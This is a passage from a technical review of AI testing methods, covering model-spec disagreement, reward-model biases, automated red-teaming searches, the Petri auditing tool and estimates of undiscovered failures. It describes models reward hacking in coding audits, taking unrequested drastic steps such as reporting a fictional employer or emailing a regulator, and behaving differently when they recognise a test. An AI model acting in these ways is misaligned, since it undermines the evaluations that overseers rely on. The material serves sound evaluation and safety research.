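Zhang and colleagues then checked whether disagreement points to problems in OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models compared the five OpenAI models' answers with the specification and decided by majority. The table counts an answer as flagged if the judges found that it broke the rules or that its compliance was unclear.

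| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five answers pass | All five flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The share of cases in which all five OpenAI models' answers were flagged for breaking the rules rose from 0.7% in the lowest range of disagreement among the models to 9.7% in the highest. If five different answers all break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. In one case, answering the request conflicted with a safety rule, while refusing conflicted with the rule to assume good intentions.

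Disagreement is therefore a useful way to decide which requests to read first, but it can't reveal a fault that all the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the specification tells them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Comparing the loan models with one another might also have missed the gender effects that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because every one favoured women.

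A high score also identifies a request without showing which of its properties matters. A tester would have to edit the request to find out, and the versions in which the user leans towards one value would be a good place to start.

### How far the judges agreed

The three judges often disagreed about the specification. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. On average, two judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time, but judges with these flagging rates would agree about 52% of the time by chance. Their agreement beyond chance is

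(72 − 52) / (100 − 52) = 0.42,

where 0 would be no better than chance and 1 would be perfect. This statistic is known as Fleiss' kappa, and 0.42 is usually considered moderate.

In one case, a user asked for a bank's method of assessing loan risk and received a simplified teaching example. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted the answer, but o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer that the assistant was not a licensed adviser. Developers can use such disputes to find rules that need clearer wording. The disputes also make the failure rates depend on how the verdicts are combined. Among requests in the highest range of disagreement, 9.7% had all five answers flagged by majority vote, but 49.4% did if one judge's objection was enough.

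### Coverage of the value pairs

From 3,307 values, one can form

3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471 pairs.

The 150,000 sampled pairs are 2.7% of these, but coverage could be lower because some pairs may have produced only refusals. Nearly all single values are covered, since each occurs in about 91 of the sampled pairs.

The figure again depends on how finely the list divides the inputs. The same values fall into 26 broad categories, which form only 325 pairs, and a random sample of this size probably includes every pair. But each sampled pair led to only one situation, in three versions. A model might handle "honesty against loyalty" differently in a job reference, a marriage or a criminal trial. The list also omits any value that did not come up in the conversations with Claude.

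### Explaining what a reward model prefers

A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model gives padded answers higher scores, users will get padded answers. The reward model takes a question and an answer as input, so testers can edit the answer and see whether the score changes.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had a language model propose possible biases and refine them over several rounds. This worked better than generating many candidates at once and keeping the best. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

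He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a model to explain these preferences. Given two answers to the same question, it suggests features that might explain why one scored higher. An editing model adds each feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. If the lower score rises and the higher score falls, the suggestion becomes a good example for further training.

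For one reward model, 48.4% of the best explainer's suggestions passed both checks, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for an older method with a fixed list of attributes. Because more than half of the best explainer's suggestions failed at least one check, a developer should test a suggestion before acting on it.

He et al. used 50 pairs of answers to identify six suspect preferences in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, including preferences for padding, restating the user's details and adding precise ranges of uncertainty. They then retrained the model on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features. Its score on a test of such weaknesses rose from 70.2 to 78.7, but only about 2.5 points of that gain came from targeting the data, because retraining on the same amount of general data raised the score to 76.2.

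In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tried a different form of explanation, using reinforcement learning to turn a reward model into a readable scoring guide.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Developers often change a model for one purpose, such as correcting a few facts, and need to know what else changed. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers that two versions of a model give to the same prompts. The method groups the prompts by topic, then uses some prompts in each group to propose a difference and others to test it. The test needs separate prompts because a model that reads two sets of answers can nearly always find some difference between them.

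GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version and describes how they differ. Another model receives the description and one unseen answer, without being told which version wrote it, and scores how well the answer fits each version. The description passes if these scores separate the two versions better than chance after controlling for false discoveries.

As a check, the researchers used prompts to give a model one of 36 personas and ran the comparison four times for each. In every run, at least one description matched the persona, even though the researchers looked only at topics other than the persona's own. On average, 65% of these topics produced a match.

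They then examined three real changes. The first transferred the reasoning style of DeepSeek-R1 to a Llama model, the second edited ten facts in another Llama model, and the third made an older Llama model forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change | Statements about personality and values (135 descriptions) | Sentence openings from Wikipedia (50) | Questions about common misconceptions (15) |
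|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning style | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Ten edited facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10.0 | 0.7 |

The model with ten edited facts often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. One of the edits involved Tirana, the capital of Albania, so it had probably affected more than its target. A standard yes-or-no questionnaire had shown almost no difference between the versions.

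The model that had been made to forget Harry Potter seemed unchanged on the statements about personality, but its completions of sentences about people and things were vaguer and less accurate. A developer who used only the personality statements would have missed this side effect.

A description can pass the test even if some of its details are wrong. Many descriptions combine several differences in tone and content, and Pope and colleagues point out that passing shows only that the description as a whole helps to tell the versions apart. A developer who cares about one of those differences has to test it separately.

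### Whether the generator can find the unexpected

The main objection to these pipelines is that they test only the patterns the generator can propose. The Spanish effect, the redundant spacing and the drift towards Albania are evidence that a generator can propose patterns the researchers did not expect. But these examples do not show how many patterns it missed.

The patterns a generator proposes depend heavily on what it reads. In the loan study, o3 read only the applications and was told to find properties that might influence "a malicious or biased human". That is a sensible way to look for prejudice, but it is unlikely to suggest redundant spacing. The generator that Pope and colleagues used read the answers, so it could describe the drift towards Albania even if nobody had suspected it. But it read only 20 answers from each version, so a behaviour that occurs in one answer in a thousand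 would have a 2% chance of appearing among them.

Planting patterns in a model can show how many a pipeline misses, provided that the test includes the step that generates candidates. Arcuschin and colleagues used prompts to give Gemma 3 27B hidden preferences for and against each of 20 properties, and their pipeline detected 34 of the 40 preferences. But they chose the properties from candidates that o3 had already proposed, so the 85% detection rate applies only to the steps after generation. The persona test did include generation, but a persona affects many answers and is therefore easier to find than a rare pattern.

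Some of the gaps can be reduced cheaply by sampling more inputs. If 1% of applications have a property, a random sample of 30 has a 26% chance of including it, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. In the study by Arcuschin and colleagues, generating proposals with o3 cost $1.19 of the $5,043 total. Having o3 read ten times as many inputs would therefore hardly affect the budget, although testing the extra candidates would.

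Repeating the search also helps, because a single run may miss an effect. In five runs on Gemma 3 12B, the loan pipeline found a gender effect every time but an effect of minority ethnicity only twice. Zhang and colleagues used three generators because models tend to write about different topics, so using several adds variety.

Adding more generators does not fill a gap that they all share. Safety measures blocked many of the requests that Zhang and colleagues tried to generate, so genuine biological and chemical risks were underrepresented in their data. Experts could write those requests by hand. Language models trained on similar text may also overlook the same properties, and none is likely to guess a meaningless string that triggers a hidden behaviour. Another generator would not have produced a result for résumé length either, because o3 had already proposed that property and the editing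 model could not isolate it.

The loan pipeline also accepts candidate properties that people write themselves, so a tester can add the rules of the lending policy, associations from the log and suggestions from loan officers, and test them all in the same way.

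## Red teaming as a search for inputs

Red teaming is a search for inputs that make a model behave badly. A red team working on the loan model might look for letters that get an applicant approved against the lender's policy. The team reads each response before choosing the next input, whereas a tester with a fixed list chooses every input in advance. The search succeeds if it finds one such input, however many attempts it takes, so red teaming is good at finding failures but poor at measuring how common they are.

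### Why a success rate is not a failure rate

Red teams usually report an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that this is normally the share of goals reached, not the share of attempts that succeed. If a team reaches 60 of its 100 goals, the rate is 60%, whether it needed one attempt per goal or a thousand.

With K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

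1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K = 392 attempts is 98%. In a published comparison, one method had 392 attempts per goal and scored 89%, while the other had a single attempt and scored 31%, so those figures don't show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain, unaltered requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, 50 times each, with a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, a judge model counted at least one answer as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 purpose-built methods scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, though with a different judge.

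The judge's mistakes also affect the rate. If a share α of the answers are truly harmful, the expected rate is

(share of harmful answers flagged) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α).

Suppose two models each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it flags 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless ones, that model's measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% for the second model, the measured rate is 46%. The first model then appears much worse, although the two are equally safe.

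Some goals are also not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activity, and judged only one to be a clear violation.

A success is still good evidence that a harmful input exists. It is harder to say what it means when a red team finds nothing. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that this depends on how well the search separates unsafe models from acceptable ones. Suppose a red team would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of

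(1 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.9) = 9.

If the team had the same success rate against unsafe models but would also break 85% of acceptable ones, the factor would be only 1.5. A skilled search can be very efficient. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as the first team's single failure to break the model, if each prompt exposed an unsafe model once in 1,000 tries and an acceptable one once in 2,000.

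Kaur's rates are illustrative, and few red teams know their own. A team can estimate its rates by running its search on models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models for testing auditors.

### Four ways to search

| Method | What the searcher lists | What guides the next attempt | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert red teaming | Often only a topic, such as fraud | The model's responses and the expert's experience | Slow, costly and uneven between people |
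| Grid of risks and strategies | Every combination of a risk category and a strategy | Which combinations still lack a success | Misses whatever the grid leaves out |
| Search that rewards novelty | Regions of the input space, or earlier attempts | How harmful the response is and how new the input is | New inputs may differ only in ways that don't matter |
| Trained investigator model | Behaviours to bring about | A reward for success, which changes the investigator itself | Settles on a few strategies |

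Human experts can recognise a kind of failure that nobody had defined in advance, which makes them hard to replace. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) lists the usual drawbacks of manual work: it takes skilled people a long time, they can't repeat it often, and they may overlook some kinds of attack. Unless the experts also log their unsuccessful attempts, nobody can tell afterwards which areas they searched.

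*AutoRedClaw* (2026) describes a tool that attacks AI agents and sorts its successes into a grid of nine risk categories and twelve strategies, which gives 108 combinations. As with the bins in earlier coverage measures, one success is enough to cover a combination. The first 500 successes included every category and every strategy. They covered more than 95 combinations for attacks that start from the agent's internal state, but only a little over 65 for attacks from its environment. Testers can use the empty combinations to decide where to search next.

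**Novelty.** Automated methods from 2023, such as PAIR and TAP, use a language model to refine prompts towards a single goal. In 2024, Rainbow Teaming instead looked for a varied collection of successes, using an approach called quality-diversity search. Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold of Failure*, apply a standard algorithm of this kind, MAP-Elites. They describe each prompt by how indirect it is and how much authority its writer claims, and divide these two scales into a grid of 25 × 25 = 625 cells. The search then works as follows:

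1. Place 100 starting prompts in the grid.
2. Pick a stored prompt, alter it and send it to the model.
3. Have a language model decide which cell the new prompt belongs in, and have two judge models score the response for harm from 0 to 1.
4. Store the new prompt if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the prompt already there.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the budget of 15,000 queries runs out.

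The table compares the results with other methods that had the same budget. A failing cell is one with a harm score above 0.5.

| Search | Llama-3-8B: cells filled | Llama-3-8B: failing cells | GPT-OSS-20B: cells filled | GPT-OSS-20B: failing cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5% | 30 | 1% | 3 |
| TAP | 42% | 255 | 26% | 68 |
| PAIR | 61% | 291 | 63% | 73 |
| MAP-Elites | 63% | 370 | 36% | 146 |

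On Llama-3-8B, every method found at least one response with the maximum harm score, so the worst failure alone would not have told them apart. (The paper also tested a method called GCG, but lists 173 failing cells for it on this model when it had filled only 45, which can't be right.)

On GPT-OSS-20B, PAIR filled far more cells than MAP-Elites but found half as many failures, so a tester should count failing cells separately from filled ones. MAP-Elites left 398 cells empty on this model, and these can't be assumed safe because nobody knows how the model would respond to prompts in them. On GPT-5-Mini, MAP-Elites filled 72% of the cells and found no failing ones. This is better evidence of safety, but only for single prompts that differ along these two scales.

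*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) searches for ways to fool models that score the steps of an argument. It uses a grid of five kinds of edit at five strengths, and states that its coverage figure applies only within those 25 cells.

**Investigator models.** Li and colleagues train an investigator model to work backwards from a list of outputs to inputs that produce them. One of their lists has 3,600 entries based on common misconceptions, and for each entry the investigator has to write a prompt that leads the target model to endorse it. The investigator first learns to predict the prompt from the answer in ordinary conversations. Further training then rewards prompts that make the desired output more probable. Once trained, it can write prompts for new targets without a fresh search each time, but it searches only for behaviours it is given.

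### Why automated searches settle on a few strategies

A search that rewards only success tends to drop a strategy that works slightly less well than another. Suppose two strategies succeed 50% and 40% of the time. The searcher starts by using them equally, then divides each round's attempts in proportion to the last round's successes. After ten rounds, the searcher uses the better strategy 1.25^10 ≈ 9.3 times as often as the other, or for about 90% of attempts. The weaker strategy, which might have exposed a different input pattern, gets only the remaining 10%.

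Li and colleagues saw this happen. Some of their investigators learned mainly to ask the target model to repeat the desired text, which works but reveals little. They therefore trained several investigators in turn and penalised each for prompts that the earlier ones would have written:

reward = log P(desired output | prompt) − λ log Q(prompt | desired output),

where P comes from the target model, Q is the average of the earlier investigators and λ sets the size of the penalty. On ordinary web text, training for success alone cut the entropy of the prompts, a measure of their variety, from 0.90 to 0.40. Combining four investigators raised it to 1.43, and the best prompts also worked better.

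In the test on misconceptions, single investigators succeeded on about 84% of the targets with 25 attempts each, while three together succeeded on 93% with 75 attempts. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra attempts rather than the variety.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured how much variety an attacker model's attacks lost during training. The 14-billion-parameter attacker learned from its successes against a smaller model, which was in turn learning to resist. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests. Tava computed the average distance between the embeddings of attacks for the same request and divided it by the same measure for the untrained attacker. A ratio of 1 means no variety was lost.

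After 24 updates, variety had fallen to 61–63% of its initial level in three runs. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Judged by success rate alone, the attacker would have seemed simply to be getting better. In two of the runs, variety rose at first, to as much as 1.66 times its initial level, so a short trial could have suggested that the updates increased variety.

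The attacks also became longer, and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28–32%. The mix of strategies also changed. One of seven strategy families grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% at the end, while the early leader fell from 53% to 16%. The runs ended differently, with the leading family accounting for 79% of successes in one and 32% in another. Repeating a search from a new random start may therefore recover some variety.

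Tava stopped training after seeing that the ratios had fallen below the target, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The experiment also had no comparison run with a different reward, so it can't show that rewarding success alone caused the narrowing. The result does agree with what Li and colleagues found.

Rewarding variety directly can help, but not reliably. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that such a reward slightly lowered success on goals like those in training, but raised it on other kinds of goal and made the successful attacks more varied. However, training collapsed when the reward was added to the settings that had worked best without it.

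### Reporting coverage beside success

STELLAR's tests of DeepSeek-V3 showed that a search can produce more successes without finding more patterns. For attacks on AI agents, *AutoPI* (2026) reports both the success rate and the number of different strategies that succeeded.

Counting strategies is a start, but it treats a strategy with one success like a strategy with fifty. *ASPIRE* (2026) adds two measures of how evenly the successes are spread. If pₖ is the share of successes in category k and there are K categories, they are usually written as

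normalised entropy = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K
Gini–Simpson index = 1 − Σ pₖ².

The second is the probability that two successes drawn at random belong to different categories. Suppose two red teams each find 100 letters that mislead the loan model, and the letters use four strategies:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per strategy | 97, 1, 1, 1 | 25, 25, 25, 25 |
| Strategies covered | 100% | 100% |
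| Normalised entropy | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.06 | 0.75 |

Team A has explored only one strategy and found three others by chance. Its uneven result could also mean that the model is far more vulnerable to that strategy than to the others, so the teams should report how often they tried each.

Coverage tends to grow with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal numbers of successes. It also labels each success by the technique that appears in the text, regardless of what the attacker intended. Because the tool builds its attacks from the same list of techniques it uses to measure coverage, the paper adds an embedding-based measure that does not depend on the list.

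### Petri: audits that start from seed instructions

In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that automates much of this work. It has four parts:

- A **seed instruction** describes in ordinary language what to investigate, such as whether a model deceives its user.
- The **auditor** is a model that plans a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tools. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
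- The **target** is the model under test.
- The **judge** is a model that scores the finished conversation for traits such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with harmful requests.

Petri therefore lists scenarios in advance but searches adaptively within each one. These are its main versions:

| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| First release | October 2025 | 111 seeds, tried on 14 models |
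| 2.0 | January 2026 | 70 new seeds, for a total of 181; a filter that sends back unrealistic actions by the auditor |
| 3.0 | May 2026 | Separate components for auditor and target; an add-on called Dish that runs the target in its real software environment; a link to Bloom, a tool that studies one behaviour in depth |

Anthropic transferred Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools, when version 3.0 came out (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic says the move should keep the tool independent of any AI developer. In its documentation, *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs now lists over 170 built-in seeds and names the UK AI Security Institute's red team as a partner.

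The seeds determine what Petri examines. If no seed involves credit decisions, Petri is unlikely to reveal how a model treats loan applicants. Anthropic acknowledged that the original 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual cases. The auditor can develop each seed in many ways, but a few audits per seed will try only a few of them. The same was true of the value pairs in the previous section.

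The mix of seeds also affects the scores. Suppose a model scores 0.5 for deception on 20 of 181 seeds and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.055. Adding 20 more seeds on which it scores 0.5 would raise the average to 0.10, though the model is the same. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore advises using the scores mainly to compare models.

A Petri result can also lead to a controlled test of input patterns. In Petri's first release, some models reported apparent wrongdoing by a fictional employer to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic removed one element of the scenario at a time and reran it on seven models. Removing the instructions that gave the model freedom to act had the largest or nearly the largest effect on every model. For GPT-5, removing them reduced the average score for this behaviour from about 0.25 to under 0.05. Some models tried to report even harmless acts, such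 as putting sugar in sweets.

### When the auditor's reading material changes the result

An auditor model responds to its own input, so a change in its instructions can alter what it finds. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, tested this with Petri on coding agents. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The audits looked for three behaviours:

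- **Reward hacking:** using an unintended workaround to complete an impossible coding task.
- **Harmful compliance:** following harmful instructions that appear among ordinary tasks.
- **Sycophancy:** supporting a bad code change when the user insists.

The auditor received no extra material, a real open-source codebase for inspiration, or transcripts of the target on a benchmark for a similar behaviour. The researchers planned 20 audits for each combination of behaviour, pair of models and material. Each audit gave the auditor up to 60 turns, and three judge models scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10. These are the average scores for reward hacking:

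| Auditor and target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5, Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With Grok 4.5 as both auditor and target, the score ranged from 1.3 to 9.1 depending only on what the auditor had to read. Someone who saw only one of these scores could conclude that the model almost never cheats or that it nearly always does. The codebase had little effect when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, but those scores were already close to the minimum.

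The transcripts came with the abstract of the benchmark's paper, and in a follow-up experiment the abstract alone produced most of the increase. The abstract may have given the auditor a clearer idea of the behaviour and how to bring it about. With seeds from another study that defined reward hacking differently, the transcripts no longer had an effect. A different set of codebases still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs.

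For the other two behaviours, neither kind of material had a consistent effect (p = 0.055 for harmful compliance and 0.095 for sycophancy). The codebase did change individual models' sycophancy scores when GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, but the changes largely cancel out in the average: DeepSeek's score fell from 5.7 to 4.1 and Grok's rose from 3.4 to 5.0. There is less evidence on harmful compliance, because GPT-5.6's safeguards blocked many of its audits and the researchers had to leave that auditor out of the analysis.

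Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have made the auditor less inventive, or that a more realistic task made the target less likely to cheat. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They recommend trying several auditors before a full study. Reporting the auditor's complete instructions with every score would also help, since the score depends on the whole test setup and not just the target.

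### Signs of a test as an input pattern

Whether an input looks like a test can change a model's behaviour. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will make it look safer than it is in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

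The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two sources of suspicion. The task may be unusual, such as an easy chance to sabotage a rival, or the environment may be implausible, with odd user messages or tool results that don't fit together. Testers can fix the environment, but changing the task may remove the situation they want to study.

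Researchers commonly measure evaluation awareness in two ways. One is to count how often the target's output mentions that it may be in a test, which misses any awareness that the output doesn't mention. The other is to show the target a test transcript and a real one and ask which is more realistic. The realism win rate is the share of comparisons that the test transcript wins, so 50% means that the target can't tell them apart. This second method probably overstates awareness, because a model may detect signs of a test when asked to look for them but not in the middle of a task.

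More realistic scenarios reduce these signs. In *Petri 2.0*, rewritten seeds and the realism filter together cut voiced suspicion by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. This raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits for reward hacking but did not significantly change the rate of hacking.

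Slater and colleagues later used the same seeds and material, which lowered hacking scores in three of four pairs on their ten-point scale. When they scored the same audits with Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no question, the difference was no longer significant. A finding of no effect may therefore be partly due to a coarse scale.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses the target model to critique the auditor's planned actions. Before each turn, a copy of the target generates feedback on how to make the planned action look more like real use. The auditor revises the action, and a copy of the target selects the more convincing version. The table shows the effect of 11 rounds of revision per turn, with judge scores from 0 to 100 in the last two columns.

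| Target | Realism win rate | Voiced suspicion | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% → 83% | 24 → 2 | 23 → 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% → 35% | 13 → 2 | 10 → 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% → 11% | 19 → under 1 | 14 → 16 |

Haiku already rated the audits as more realistic than the real conversations. The increase in concerning behaviour was clear for Haiku and Sonnet but within the margin of error for Opus.

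The revisions made the scenarios longer, more gradual and less openly harmful as well as more realistic, so the results don't establish that the models had been hiding bad behaviour during the less realistic tests. In a related experiment, Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, whereas it had refused in the original audits of the same scenarios, where the harm was stated openly. GPT-5.5's score fell instead, because its concerning behaviour had come largely from drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the revised scenarios no longer provoked them.

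Making a test more realistic can also stop it from testing what it was meant to test. In *Petri 2.0*, some models took fewer unrequested actions after the changes, apparently because the opportunities for misbehaviour had become so subtle that the models overlooked them. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that their revised audits followed the seed instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5. When they spent a similar budget on longer audits with several branches, the worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the revised audits but was less realistic. Testers who mainly want to find failures might therefore prefer the longer audits, but there is more reason to use the realistic ones if they suspect that the model behaves well only under observation.

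Using the same task in real and simulated sessions gives a cleaner measure of the environment. Ahlqvist and colleagues began audits with the first messages from 50 real coding sessions and compared each audit with the original session. The best single technique won less than 20% of the comparisons for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so these models could usually tell which session was simulated even when the task was real.

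A tester with white-box access can alter the model's activations instead of the input. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites an experiment in which doing so reduced test-aware behaviour and made the outputs more like those in ordinary use.

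## Estimating what a search has missed

Every search leaves most inputs untested, so a tester needs to estimate what the search missed. The estimate is most reliable when the test inputs are a random sample of those from real use.

### When a random sample contains no failures

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 applications at random from those the lender receives, and the model handles all of them correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

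(1 − p)^3,000.

If a randomly sampled input causes a failure with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent tests is (1 − p)^3000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so if all 3,000 tests pass, 0.1% is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For other sample sizes with no failures, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests.

A failure rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 failures a day in a service that answers a million queries daily. The tester would need three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one failure a day.

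The bound applies to the average over all applications. If only 30 of the 3,000 letters mention a minority religion, the upper bound for those letters alone is 9.5%. The sample can also miss a rare pattern. If one application in 10,000 has a property that always causes a wrong decision, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 has it.

The bound also depends on how reliably the oracle detects failures. If a judge model detects only 80% of them, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.125%, and it doesn't cover any kind of failure that the judge never detects.

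### Counting the failure types seen once

If the tests do reveal failures, their frequencies contain information about the ones still missing. Suppose 2,000 random tests reveal 30 types of failure, 12 of which occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test shows a new type is

types seen exactly once / tests = 12 / 2,000 = 0.6%.

I. J. Good published this estimate of the unseen mass in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. To see why it works, we can set aside each test in turn and check whether the other 1,999 include its type of failure. For 12 of the tests, or 0.6%, they do not, so the next test should reveal a new type of failure about 0.6% of the time.

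An estimate based on 12 cases is imprecise. If five other types occurred exactly twice, the usual approximation gives a standard error of √(12 + 2 × 5) / 2,000, or 0.23 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 0.1% to 1.1%. Guarantees that hold for every distribution are much looser. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses one that, with 2,000 tests, would place the unseen mass only within 4.3 percentage points of its average, at 95% confidence.

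In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought this kind of estimate to software testing. He compared a tester to an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and estimates how many species remain undiscovered. In his main example, a fuzzer (a tool that generates program inputs automatically) tested an image-processing library for a week, and each path through the program's code counted as a species.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
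|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen exactly once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen exactly twice | 70 | 42 |
| Estimated chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row relies on another estimate from ecology, which puts the number of unseen species at about

(species seen once)² / (2 × species seen twice).

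After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, and the estimate was that about 1,430 more remained unseen. That estimate was too high. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408, so the paths found in the first 12 hours were about 91% of that total.

For the loan model, the same formula gives 12² / (2 × 5), or about 14 unseen types of failure. The tester would have found about two-thirds of the types, and the unseen third would together affect only 0.6% of applications. The true number of unseen types could be much higher if that 0.6% includes many very rare ones.

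Böhme's figures describe the inputs that his fuzzer can generate, which may differ greatly from what people send. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the formula to user reports instead, to estimate the share of users who will meet a defect that nobody has reported. This requires a record of every encounter. An ordinary bug list has one entry per defect, so every defect would appear to have occurred once.

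They call the estimate an upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. The formula also gives zero whenever no type occurs exactly once, as it would for the 3,000 tests without a failure, where the true rate could still be 0.1%.

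The usual estimate can also be wrong when one test reveals several types of failure. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an example in which the hundredth test of a program reaches a long section of code for the first time. The number of code elements seen once jumps to 1,021, so the estimated probability of finding something new becomes 1,021/100, an impossible 10.21. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100. On eight real programs, their method's median error was a fifth of the usual method's. Chatbot testers should count the same way, because a single conversation can contain several new kinds of misbehaviour.

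### How the division of inputs changes the estimate

The Good–Turing formula can also estimate the chance that the next input will be of a new kind, whether or not the model handles it correctly. Suppose the tester sorts 2,000 random applications into the 288 combinations from the loan example. If ten combinations occur exactly once, the chance that the next application has a new combination is about 0.5%. If the tester also sorted by postcode, age and reason for borrowing, every application might be unique. All 2,000 combinations would then occur once, and the estimate would be 100%, even though the applications and the model were the same.

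Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, a paper from April 2026, extend the idea from unseen kinds of input to those with too few examples. If N(x) is the number of examples of kind x and P(x) is its probability in use, the blind-spot mass is

B(τ) = the sum of P(x) over all x with N(x) < τ,

where τ is the number of examples the developer considers sufficient. With τ = 1, this is the unseen mass.

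One of their datasets contains 1,533 five-second recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity gives 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt gives 44, and adding the intensity of movement gives 78. The blind-spot mass rises with each division, because the same recordings are spread over more kinds.

With a finer division of another motion dataset, about 95% of the probability belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. The figure was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Pal and colleagues take this match as evidence of a general property of machine learning systems. The evidence is weak because both figures depend on the size of the dataset and on how finely the researchers divided it. Merging similar diagnoses would have lowered the hospital figure.

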